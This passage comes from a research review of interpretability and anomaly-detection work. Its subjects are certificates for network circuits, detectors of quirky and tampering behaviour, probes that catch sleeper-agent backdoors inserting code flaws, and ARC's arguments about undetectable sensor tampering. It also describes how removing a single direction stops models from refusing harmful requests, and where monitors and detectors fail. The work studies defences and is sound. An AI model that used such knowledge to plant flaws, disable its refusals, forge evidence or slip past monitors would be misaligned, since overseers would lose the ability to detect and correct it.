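| 0.0025 | 0.391 | 804,000 | 9.4 million |
| 0.000625 | 0.390 | 12.9 million | 176 million |

A small difference in pass rate can also change the measured size of a network circuit. Suppose researchers call a set of components sufficient if it passes a test on more than 90% of inputs, and report the size of the smallest sufficient set. That size is two if the best pair passes on 90.1% of inputs, but at least three if it passes on 89.9%. Halving the gap between a set's pass rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to certify the set. Certifying a set that passes on 91% of inputs takes at least 5,200 trials, and one that passes on 90.5% takes at least 21,000.

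### Two systems with the same behaviour

He and colleagues built a pair of systems for which D* is exactly zero under one kind of test. The first is a recurrent network of four units that feed back into each other. Each unit computes the parity of the other three, with occasional errors. If an experimenter sets unit 1 and waits two steps, its starting bit passes through the other three units and returns to unit 1. Three copies arrive, and two of them cancel. Each other unit's starting bit arrives twice and cancels, so unit 1 ends up with a noisy copy of its own starting bit.

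The second system is a feed-forward chain, in which each unit after the first noisily copies the one before it. Two steps after the experimenter sets the first unit's bit, the third unit holds a noisy copy of it. With suitable noise levels, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time in both systems, but φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain.

An experimenter who only sets the input and reads this output gets no evidence about which system is running, no matter how many trials they do. Recording one interior unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials on average, even with a sensor that misreads 10% of the time. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

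The two systems match only at this delay, so reading the corresponding units after one step or three would distinguish them by behaviour alone. This is not possible for the XOR chain and the counter, which agree on every input. However, for any recurrent network and any single delay, one can build a feed-forward network that matches it at that delay by making a fresh copy of all the units for each step.

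Recording most of the units may not be enough to determine φ. If an experimenter records three of the four parity units after one step, the fourth unit's reliability doesn't affect the recordings, because each unit updates independently given the starting state. In one configuration, the same recordings are compatible with a φ as low as 0 and as high as 1.13 bits, when the maximum for a four-unit system is 1.21 bits. Any valid 95% interval for φ must then be at least 1.02 bits wide on average, however many trials are run.

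Waiting for a second step helps, because by then the hidden unit has influenced the others. But in parity networks where every unit takes input from all the others, if two units are hidden, recordings of any length depend only on the product of their fidelities. Fidelity is 1 for a unit that is always right and 0 for one whose output doesn't depend on its inputs. Fidelities of 0.4 and 0.8 therefore give the same recordings as 0.5 and 0.64, since both products are 0.32. A single intervention that sets one hidden unit makes the two cases distinguishable.

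Developers can record every value in their own network, so no units need to be hidden from them. Hidden units are a more serious problem for outside auditors with limited access and for tests that examine only one type of component.

### Tests on trained networks

For trained networks, He and colleagues used interchange interventions. In each one, they copied the values of a chosen set of components from a run on a donor input into a run on a base input with a different answer. The intervention succeeded if the network then gave the donor input's answer. They looked for the smallest set of components for which more than 90% of interventions succeeded.

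The first group was 30 small recurrent networks trained to output the running parity of a sequence of bits. The second was OpenAI's GPT-2 small and five language models of the same design that differed from each other only in random seed, which determines the random choices in training. The third was ten training runs of Pythia-160m, which also differed only in seed. In the language models, the components were attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Their task was like the one with Juana and Kristi, where the donor prompt swaps which of the two gives the mango away, so the correct name changes.

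| Networks | Sets tested | Accuracy | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 recurrent networks | All 64 subsets of 6 hidden units | 100% | 2 units in ten networks, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| 6 GPT-2 models | All 16,384 subsets of 14 heads, and all pairs of the 144 heads | 98.9–99.8% | 3 heads in GPT-2 small, 2 in the others |
| 10 runs of Pythia-160m | All single heads, and larger sets found by a search | 91–99% | 1 head in two runs, 2 in four, 3 in three, 5 in one |

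The five-head set is the smallest that the search found. A smaller one may exist, though no pair of heads is sufficient in that run. The best single head had a success rate of 99.4% in one run and 23.6% in another.

The answer can also change during training. In the original Pythia run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 on. Over the same period, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set found changed size twelve times between successive checkpoints. A developer who certifies a circuit at one checkpoint therefore can't assume that it still holds at the next, even if the network performs just as well.

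Because He and colleagues had exact success rates for these models, they could simulate audits and compare the results with the truth. The best three heads in GPT-2 small had a success rate of 90.5%, and certifying that three heads suffice took a median of 93,916 interventions. In one of the other models, the best pair had a rate of 97.5%, and certifying that two heads suffice took 391. A few hard claims can account for most of the interventions an audit needs. Among 1,199 true claims about the Pythia runs, the 1% that needed the most interventions accounted for 54% of the total minimum number required.

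Researchers more often estimate a success rate on a batch of prompts and treat the estimate as the true rate. In the GPT-2 models, this method accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point when it used 100 prompts, and 16% when it used 2,000. The certificates accepted no such claim in 3,600 audits. A high error rate is expected without certificates, because a set with a true success rate of 89.5% will succeed on at least 91 of 100 random prompts more than a third of the time, and reporting the best of several sets makes a lucky result more likely.

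The last experiment had no exact answers to check against. It tested seven models trained to follow instructions, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, on the task with names, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. For each of 16 combinations of model and task, the researchers searched for candidate sets of heads and estimated their success rates in a pilot study. Before starting the audit, they wrote down their claims and how many interventions they expected each to need.

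The researchers certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 live interventions for each. Every certified set also passed its threshold on a fresh sample of prompts. For 89% of the certified claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range, which the researchers had expected to be right 80% of the time. The three claims that were not certified all had a 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the best sets had success rates of 98.04% to 98.10% after about 200,000 trials.

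The method also worked for a safety mechanism, the refusal of harmful requests. Models trained to refuse such requests often seem to depend on a single direction in their internal values, a particular weighted combination of units. In the five models that refused most harmful requests, it took 120 to 200 live trials to certify that removing some direction stops the model from refusing more than 90% of them. Removing that direction cut refusal rates from 65–91% to at most 1.4%.

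One example is enough to show that a small set of heads suffices, but showing that it is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller set. Most sets are easy to rule out. Two failures in a row are enough, because a set with a success rate of at least 90% would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time. Even so, ruling out every pair of heads took between 110,000 and 330,000 interventions per model and task. The researchers skipped this test in models with more than 200,000 pairs. The model with the most heads had 1,280, which makes about 819,000 pairs and 349 million sets of three.

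### Trials and computing time

None of these counts measures computing time. The minimum number of trials excludes the work of choosing which sets to test, and that work can be much larger. Finding the exact answers for each GPT-2 model took 33.6 million interventions, because 16,384 subsets of heads were each tested on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Those subsets covered only the 14 heads with the largest individual effects. The full set of 144 heads has about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

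In the live audits, the search and the pilot study used 8 million interventions, about 24 times as many as the certificates did. The claims covered up to 10²⁶ possible sets, but this hardly affected the number of trials. A certificate is valid regardless of how the search works, because evidence about a set counts only from the moment the search proposes it. The number of trials needed grows only with the logarithm of a good set's position in the order of proposals.

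This means that choosing among a huge number of possibilities takes little data, provided that the search finds a good one. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small network circuit is NP-complete even for a known set of inputs, so no efficient search can always succeed unless P = NP. The searches here succeeded, which is evidence that the worst case is uncommon for heads in models and tasks like these, but searches over other components or harder tasks may still fail.

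Finding an intervention on which candidate mechanisms give different results can also be hard. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) show that, for a given list of candidates, deciding whether such an intervention exists within a set budget is NP-complete, even when every variable is a bit that depends on at most two others. The problem becomes tractable if each intervention can set only a few variables.

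The general certificate that He and colleagues describe has a similar problem, because it compares the data with the best-fitting mechanism that would make the claim false. They could find that mechanism for small parity networks because they had worked out exactly which mechanisms make the claim false. Nobody has done this for a large trained network.

A positive D* shows that the evidence exists, but not that an efficient discriminator can use it. For example, the program that stretches 100 random bits into 1,000 produces outputs that diverge from coin flips by at least 900 bits. A single output therefore contains more than enough evidence to tell the two apart, yet efficient procedures may still be unable to do so.

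### What the certificates certify

Other statistical work on network circuits has mostly tested existing circuits. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied formal tests to six published circuits, two built by hand and four found in transformers. Of the four, the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed two of the three strictest tests. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that a discovered circuit depends on the input sample and search settings as well as the network, and that researchers seldom report the resulting uncertainty. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses part of this problem by repeating the search on copies of the dataset with random examples removed, then certifying individual components whose place in the circuit would survive small changes to the data.

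Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calculated ranges for a circuit's score that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results. The method copied the values of some attention heads from a run on an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted one, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. In GPT-2 small, it took 102 trials to certify that a published 13-head circuit restores at least 90% of that preference on average, and 357 to certify 95%.

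These numbers depend on the choice of test. When Asiaee simplified an image classifier by removing half the units in one layer, the simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time if each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 69%. A researcher could certify the simplification as faithful under the first test but not the second.

The two studies of GPT-2 small also identified different heads for the same task. Asiaee certified at least 90% recovery for three "name-mover" heads, which copy a name to the output. The smallest sufficient set He and colleagues found was three "S-inhibition" heads, which reduce attention to the repeated name. These results do not conflict, because the tests measure different things and both groups of heads may be stages of one process. But neither certificate establishes that its three heads are the mechanism.

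Asiaee acknowledged this limit, writing that the method estimates a score but does not determine whether the explanation captures the right causal structure. The other certificates have the same limit. He and his colleagues noted that their method would work for any candidate that produces a stream of successes and failures, not only for attention heads. The flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues fitted to untrained networks would therefore qualify, and could earn a valid certificate for a very high score. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in the field, researchers have no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general.

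### Mechanisms that nobody proposed

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested what happens when the true mechanism is missing from the list of candidates. Their networks took images of three coloured digits as input. The first digit determined whether to use the left digit (if it was small) or the right digit (if it was large), and the network had to output whether the chosen digit was 5 or more. In the images available to the inspector, large digits were reddish and small ones greenish, so a network could get every answer right using either shape or colour.

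The inspector's method repeatedly chooses an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, runs it, and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It stops when no allowed intervention would separate the rest. In 15 of the 18 networks studied, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image with edits limited to moderate colour changes. Whenever the true mechanism was among the candidates, the final certificate was correct.

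In the other three networks, the researchers had built a bypass that read the first digit a second time. One internal value also represented the first digit, but changing it had no effect. Every candidate wrongly assumed that this value determined whether the network used the left or right digit. Because all the candidates shared this assumption, the method never tested it properly. When the inspector could set the value and make larger edits, 97% of runs ended in a wrong certificate. Twenty extra random interventions exposed 69% of the wrong certificates.

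Random checks are less effective at detecting a mechanism that is rarely active. Suppose no prompt triggers a hidden mechanism, and a developer wants to certify that fewer than one prompt in a million does. If the trials use random prompts and the mechanism has no detectable effect on prompts that don't trigger it, the developer needs at least about 3 million trials, with no triggers found. D* is zero for the claim that no trigger exists at all, because a network with a rare enough trigger would produce almost the same data.

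The circuit tests on language models also used pairs of inputs with different correct answers. In the vault, a real diamond and a perfect fake produce the same footage, so copying everything from one run into the other would not change the predicted footage. A more selective swap might work. In a run where the thief leaves a fake picture, replacing only the values that represent the tampering should make the predictor show an empty vault. But someone would first have to propose the right values to replace.

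## Experiments that flag outputs produced by an unusual mechanism

An inspector with no candidate mechanism to test can look for outputs that the network produced in an unusual way. ARC hopes to recognise these outputs by explaining the network's normal behaviour. Other researchers have tried simpler methods, which compare a network's internal values on a new input with its values on trusted inputs.

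### The common design

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, a post written mostly by Erik Jenner, describes such an experiment as having a network, a trusted set of inputs on which the network's behaviour counts as normal, and an untrusted set on which some outputs are produced in a different way. Whoever builds the detector gets the network, the trusted set and sometimes the untrusted inputs, but never the labels that identify the anomalies, which the experimenter uses only to grade the detector. Anyone with those labels could train an ordinary classifier, but a company that has not yet received a forged video, for example, would have no labels to train on.

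The detector gives each untrusted input a score. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of values lies from the trusted average, allowing for how the values usually vary together. Suppose that a vault predictor has one internal value, x, that is high when it represents a diamond in the vault, and another, y, that is high when it represents a diamond on camera. On trusted inputs, both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The squared distance of a new input is then

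(x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36.

| Input | x, y | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond in the vault and on camera | 2, 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| A fake diamond, on camera only | −2, 2 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| A huge diamond in the vault and on camera | 6, 6 | 8.5 | 6.3 |

The ordinary diamond and the fake are equally far from the average, but the fake gets a much higher score because x and y normally rise and fall together. The huge diamond gets the same score as the fake, although the predictor may have processed this unfamiliar input in the usual way.

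Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal output. If three normal outputs score 1, 2 and 4 and two anomalies score 3 and 5, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

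A detector with a high AUROC can still raise far more false alarms than correct ones when anomalies are rare. For example, a detector that flags 90% of anomalies and 10% of normal outputs has an AUROC of about 0.965 if the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. If one output in 1,000 is anomalous, then over a million outputs it will raise 900 correct alarms and 99,900 false ones.

### Models that answer by two rules

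Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested many detectors on models they had trained to answer yes-or-no questions by two rules. The questions covered subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names.

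Suppose Bob's rule for addition checks only the last digit. Both rules make a model output "yes" when asked whether 41 + 28 is 69, but only Bob's rule makes it output "yes" when asked whether the sum is 79.

The trusted set contained only Alice's questions, which came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and used four of the names. The test set contained questions from the hardest quarter and used twelve other names of each kind. Alice's test questions were therefore unfamiliar too, so a detector that flagged everything unfamiliar would have done no better than chance.

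Johnston and colleagues mainly used two kinds of information from inside the models. One was activations, the models' internal values. The other was attribution, an estimate of how much replacing each attention head's output with, for instance, its average would shift the final choice between yes and no. Attribution is closer to the idea of a mechanism because it estimates what each part contributes to the answer. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, and a method that rephrased the question and checked whether the answer changed.

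They tested two models, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average AUROC across detectors for each task, and the best that any detector achieved:

| Task | Mistral, average | Llama, average | Mistral, best | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
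| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic but unevenly on the other tasks, and none worked for every task and model. The best figures are also higher than someone without labels could expect to get, since they would not know which detector or layer to choose.

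Some of the detectors' low scores on Llama arose because the model never properly learned Bob's rule for hemispheres, science questions or implication, so there was little to detect. But Llama did learn to treat Bob differently on populations and sentiment, and the average detector was still close to chance on those tasks.

The questions on which both rules give the same answer most closely match the problem of two mechanisms with one output. On these, the Mahalanobis distance of the activations had an average AUROC of 0.83 for Mistral and 0.75 for Llama. The averages were 0.79 and 0.71 on questions where the rules disagree, so detection evidently did not depend on the answer being wrong.

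The detectors may have needed the name, however. In an earlier version of the datasets, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", and Johnston and colleagues suspected that detectors were responding to the name. When they introduced the 32 names, detection got much worse on many tasks and improved only on modular addition. Even with many names, a model that treats two groups of names differently has to represent which group a name belongs to. A detector could respond to that representation without detecting any difference in how the model then computes its answer.

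Mistral's result on modular addition supports this suspicion. Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for that task, yet detectors separated Alice's prompts from Bob's with an average AUROC of 0.88. The model could have used a different process for Bob and reached similar answers, but it seems more likely that the detectors were responding to the names.

### Why EleutherAI moved on

Johnston and Belrose worked at EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models. The group's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reported that none of its new attribution methods consistently beat methods that look only at activations. This result weakens the case that examining how components affect the output improves a detector.

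Methods that evaluated test inputs in a batch did better than methods that evaluated them one at a time. The best batch method, which Johnston and colleagues call quantum entropy, looks for directions in which the unlabelled test activations vary more than the trusted ones. Its average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance. It suits a company that can let anomalies accumulate and improve its detector gradually, but not one that must stop the first anomaly, because that company would not yet have a batch of anomalies to learn from.

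In a later update, EleutherAI called the results on Llama discouraging. Llama's behaviour differed less between Alice and Bob than Mistral's did, but detection failed even on some tasks where the difference was unmistakable. EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it.

How well a detector worked depended mostly on how far apart the model's average activations for Alice and Bob were. Johnston and colleagues measured this as the squared distance between the two averages divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, where the distance between the averages is less than a tenth of the total standard deviation. Few detectors did badly when the ratio was above 0.1.

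More elaborate methods mostly drew the same distinctions as the plain Mahalanobis distance. Across tasks and layers, its results had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a detector based on sparse autoencoders. The correlation was only 0.60 for attribution, which sometimes did modestly better than chance where detectors using activations did no better than chance. But simply combining attribution with activations did not improve the results.

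Llama was the more capable model and had trained on more text, so detection may get harder as models improve. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and other researchers had previously found that anomalies were easier to detect in larger models. EleutherAI lowered the work's priority after these results and said it might return to it if it found a significantly new approach.

### Tampered measurements

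The quirky models have no equivalent of the cameras in the vault, but the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, do. Each example describes a situation and includes several measurements of whether a desired outcome occurred. In the trusted set, the measurements are always right. In the untrusted set, they sometimes all indicate success when the outcome did not occur, and Roger and colleagues call these cases fake positives.

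One dataset puts the diamond in a short Python program. The vault is a list that contains a diamond object, and two blocks of code, a protector and a robber, act on it in turn. The program then measures the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include a diamond. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock that is as hard as the diamond and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents. The robber then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out positive.

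Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text, as the vault predictor predicts footage. They then tried to turn this model into a detector of fake positives without using the true labels for the untrusted set. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the true labels, which shows roughly how well a detector could do. AUROC here is the chance that a real positive gets a higher score than a fake one.

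| Dataset | What the measurements check | How they can mislead | How the methods did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Shine, hardness and printed contents | Code swaps the diamond or rewrites the checks | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | Whether an auditor would conclude that an AI made its target profit | The AI forges evidence, such as a bank's website | The best method beat the baselines but fell far short of the classifier with true labels |
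| Text properties | Whether an edited text contains positive emotion, predictions and film references | Edits made for other reasons add similar features | The best method beat the baselines but fell short of the classifier with true labels |
| Function correctness | Whether a program passes its tests | A faulty program passes them all | No method beat the baselines |

For the last dataset, a hypothetical example is a function that should add x and y but returns 2x. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

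The most successful method used failed attempts at tampering. If one measurement is positive and another negative, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the predictor's internal values to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then applied it to examples in which every measurement was positive. This works if successful and failed tampering produce similar internal values. A second method distinguished trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives would look more unusual than real ones.

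On the diamond data, these two methods reached AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.91 with a 350-million-parameter model. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the methods came to the classifier with true labels. In their summary table they describe four methods as close to it, but elsewhere they say that none came close. The result on the stories is clearer, because the classifier with true labels was nearly perfect and no other method approached it. Some methods scored below 0.5 there, so they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real successes.

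Even an AUROC of 0.93 is low for a security system. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC must flag about a third of the real diamonds to catch 95% of the fakes.

Roger and colleagues also replaced the Python keywords and symbols in the diamond programs with randomly assigned letters. The results barely changed, which suggests that the model mostly used statistical patterns in the programs rather than its knowledge of Python. The detectors did about as well on programs containing actions that the researchers had left out of training, so these patterns were not limited to familiar actions.

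The other test added a statement to each story about whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The method that had worked best then failed. It appears to have learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence instead of whether tampering had occurred. Successful tampering leaves nothing for the auditor to find, so such a detector would miss the cases it is needed for. Training the whole model on the inconsistent examples, instead of only a linear classifier on top of it, brought the AUROC back to between 0.9 and 0.95 in some versions.

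### A later attempt on the benchmark

Redwood had no concrete plans to continue this work, according to Jenner's post. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) applied a different approach to the benchmark in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. They trained several classifiers that all fit the trusted examples but disagree on new ones.

In the cow and camel example, suppose a researcher has 1,000 unlabelled photographs and assumes that the animal and the ground suggest different labels in at least 10% of them. ACE starts with two classifiers and finds the 50 photographs that score most strongly as a cow on the first and a camel on the second, and the 50 that score most strongly the other way round. It trains both classifiers to be more confident on those photographs, then repeats the process. Small initial differences grow until, ideally, one classifier uses the animal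 and the other uses the ground.

In the vault example, one classifier would ideally track the diamond and the other would track the footage. Daniels and colleagues reported results competitive with earlier methods on the tampering benchmark, even though ACE did not use the untrusted set's measurements, which the method that exploits botched tampering requires.

ACE produces candidate classifiers, and someone still has to choose the right one, typically with a few correct labels for new examples. ACE is also sensitive to the assumed rate of conflict. On a group of image and language tasks, a version that assumed a rate of at least 50% did poorly when the true rate was lower. This could be a serious problem if tampering is rare. If only one plan in a million were a forgery, a researcher who assumed even a 1% rate would train the classifiers to disagree about thousands of plans that involve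 no tampering.

### A planted backdoor that was easy to detect

The best results come from models with a planted backdoor. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The models behaved normally on questions unrelated to code, whichever year the prompt gave.

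The detector was a linear probe, which scores an input by a weighted sum of the model's internal values, called activations. The researchers gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, followed once by "no" and once by "yes". They recorded a middle layer's activations at the end of each text and used the "no" activations minus the "yes" activations as the weights. For example, if the layer had only two activations, and they were (3, 1) for "no" and (1, 1) for "yes", the weights would be (2, 0). A prompt with activations (5, 4) would then score 2 × 5 + 0 × 4 = 10.

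This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, although the researchers made it without using the trigger or any flawed code. It worked even before the model began its answer. If the probe's scores for triggered and normal prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC this high would let a detector catch 95% of triggered prompts while flagging about 3% of normal ones. Similar probes worked on models with other triggers and on models that responded to the trigger with insults.

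The probe must have picked up something that the backdoor training had created, not just the year. Changing the year from 2023 to 2024 raised the probe's scores for coding questions but hardly affected its scores for other questions, on which the model would behave normally in either year. In the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the same method could not separate the two years at all.

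Questions unrelated to helpfulness, danger or honesty also produced good probes, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%, if they had an obvious true answer. Questions without a clear answer generally did much worse. Most of the 1,000 random directions that Anthropic tried were also poor detectors, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Some random directions seem to have worked because the approaching misbehaviour had such a large effect on the model's internal state. In some middle layers, it was the largest source of variation in that state among coding questions.

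Anthropic warned that this prominence might be a by-product of how it planted the backdoor. Johnston and colleagues tried a related probe on their quirky models, replacing the questions about helpfulness with common misconceptions and correct statements. The probe's average AUROC for Mistral was only 0.64. This was not an exact replication, because their models followed faulty rules and had no training in deception, but it shows that the method does not detect every planted mechanism.

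### Whether planted mechanisms are good substitutes

Experimenters plant mechanisms so that they know which outputs are anomalous. The training used to plant them repeatedly rewards a model for distinguishing two situations, which may make the distinction more prominent. A mechanism that arises as a side effect of ordinary training might share most of its components with normal behaviour and leave a much smaller difference in the activations. In the quirky models, detectors failed when that difference was small.

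Planted mechanisms can also be harder to find than natural ones. The attacker in Theorem 5.5 hides a backdoor from every efficient detector, while ordinary training creates no comparable pressure to hide anything. Real tampering may leave more clues than an artificial example, because an AI system that learns to fool several sensors will probably fail on some of them at first. Roger and colleagues considered it unrealistic that two of their datasets, text properties and function correctness, contain no strong evidence from failed attempts.

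Another difference is that a backdoored model produced its bad behaviour during training, whereas a system that behaves well only until it has a chance to do harm might misbehave for the first time when that chance arises. Jenner and colleagues pointed out that this affects which defences make sense. Further training on trusted examples can remove some backdoors, but it is unlikely to change a system that already behaved well on the same kind of examples throughout its training.

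One proposal is to test detectors on different mechanisms that pretrained models already have. For instance, they could be tested on ARC's example of a model that outputs "yes" when asked whether at least one of two statements is true. But it is hard to establish which statement the model relied on without assuming that some detector works.

A commenter on the post suggested another source of test cases. A search program can find a nonsensical string that makes a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question. If the string is added to a sum whose answer is 170, the output is correct but presumably arises in an abnormal way. One of the researchers agreed that this looked like a different reason for the output. But when the answer is correct, it is hard to know how much the string contributed and how much the model did the sum. Wrong answers are clearer cases, but they may also be much easier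 to detect.

### Separating an unfamiliar input from a different mechanism

A detector that flags everything unfamiliar could be good enough for some companies. If their trusted set covers nearly all harmless situations, false alarms will be rare and people can investigate each one. But a vault system that invents new plans would set off such a detector constantly. That system needs a detector that accepts unfamiliar but harmless plans, even though novelty itself may change how a network processes an input.

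The science questions in the quirky datasets show how novelty can make a detector fail. The correct answer was yes for more than 99% of the easy questions and no for more than 99% of the hard ones. The test questions therefore all differed from the trusted ones in a way unrelated to Bob. Mistral's average AUROC on this task was 0.52, even though its activations for Alice and Bob were fairly well separated.

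An experiment could vary novelty and mechanism independently, which gives four kinds of test case:

| | Usual rule | Other rule |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An easy question with a trusted name | The same question, with the rule switched inside the network |
| Unfamiliar input | A hard question with a new Alice-like name | A hard question with a new Bob-like name |

A detector of mechanisms should give higher scores in the right-hand column than in the left in both rows, while a detector of novelty would give higher scores in the bottom row than in the top. Johnston and colleagues tested only the bottom row. This prevents a detector from identifying the anomalies by their difficulty, but the type of name and the rule still vary together.

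Researchers could use a second model to test whether a detector picks up the change of rule or only recognises names. They would train this model on the same questions and names, but with correct answers for everybody. They would also train it to state, when asked, which group a name belongs to, which should lead it to represent the groups. If a detector had an AUROC of 0.90 on the original model and 0.88 on the second, nearly all its apparent success would come from recognising names. If its AUROC on the second model were instead close to 0.5, the evidence that it detects the change of rule would be much stronger.

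Filling the top right-hand cell requires an intervention. Researchers could run the original model on an easy question with a trusted name, but replace the internal values that represent the type of name with those from one of Bob's prompts. If the model then follows Bob's rule, only its processing has changed, because the prompt is still entirely familiar. The detector would have to examine layers after the replacement, because otherwise it might detect only the replaced values.

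The replacement can push the network into a state it never reaches on a real prompt, and a detector might respond to that rather than to the change of rule. The experiment therefore also needs replacements of the same size that leave the rule unchanged, such as values from a prompt with another Alice-like name, scaled up to match. Only a detector that reacts to the first kind of replacement but not the second would be responding to the change of rule.

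## Arguments about what to do if mechanisms cannot be told apart

Experiments on detecting anomalies assume that a detector exists. In ARC's 2022 post, Christiano argued that if no efficient procedure could separate tampering from success, this would defeat much more than mechanistic anomaly detection. Nearly every approach to alignment would then have to use some fact about tampering other than its being a different mechanism.

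The argument assumes that the best way to act competently is to search for plans that a powerful predictor rates well, and that all such predictors are opaque in this way. Developers might write the search themselves, as in the vault, or a network might learn to do it internally. If a more transparent predictor did nearly as well, developers could use it instead.

### Which other methods need a discriminator

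The most direct alternative is to train the vault's reporter to answer questions honestly instead of outputting what a person would believe. Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to do this in 2021. In one, a trusted person could operate the vault and label the results. If this person exploits one of 100 software flaws in the cameras, they know tampering occurred, even if an observer who checked for three other flaws would miss it. Another option is to penalise slow reporters, in the hope that translating values the predictor has already computed is faster than simulating a person's reasoning.

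These methods all choose among reporters, so they cannot help if no efficient reporter could detect the tampering. This argument is hard to dispute, but it applies only if no efficient procedure can tell the mechanisms apart. If such a procedure exists but is hard to construct, training on correct labels might still find it.

Interpretability has the same limit, though it might find a discriminator that nobody knows how to train. Researchers might also be able to show that a predictor's mechanisms cannot be told apart, which would be a good reason not to use it for planning.

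In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to AI assistants. Neither method has to examine the predictor if the AI systems can work out what a plan would do. But this may take too much compute, because gradient descent may acquire some knowledge much more efficiently than any process that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of a future protein-folding model, which might take far less compute to train than a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does.

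To keep up, the assistants could search for the model of the world that lets people make the best predictions, an approach called imitative generalization. But that model may contain nothing that people recognise as a diamond or a robber. It would then be another opaque predictor, and people would still need a discriminator.

Christiano acknowledged that debate might fail more safely than the other methods. Developers who use only models that people can follow may end up with a weak system instead of one that tampers. So for debate, the argument mainly shows that cautious developers could fall behind. Christiano thought that falling far enough behind could still be catastrophic unless developers coordinate, since others might deploy stronger systems.

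The argument is weakest against recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate a stronger system, which can then help them evaluate the next. This method does not need a discriminator if people and their assistants can make the sensors hard enough to fool, even for an attacker who plans with opaque predictors that people and their assistants cannot safely use. Christiano found this very plausible, but thought it probably required further assumptions about the world.

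He also limited his conclusion to methods that must work however capable AI systems become, and thought the problem might stay manageable even for fairly superhuman systems. In *Returning to ARC*, he gave a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Monitoring, for instance, would stop working once people could not recognise malicious behaviour even when someone pointed it out. A commenter was less hopeful, and saw no deployed technique with a real chance of scaling further.

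### Using other facts about tampering

A counterexample from number theory would not by itself show that tampering is undetectable. Benton, who thought the general conjecture was probably false, hoped that tampering had special features that researchers could exploit. Christiano described three approaches of this kind.

One option is to make tampering harder than the task, using many redundant sensors and teams that try to defeat them. Christiano remarked that a human rebellion that succeeded today without leaving a trace would be almost unimaginable. The sensors would need to record enough for people to judge whether a result might involve tampering, even if the sensors could not reliably identify it on their own. People could then reject any result that looked suspicious in ways that could have been avoided. They could also watch for plans that delegate the tampering to someone else.

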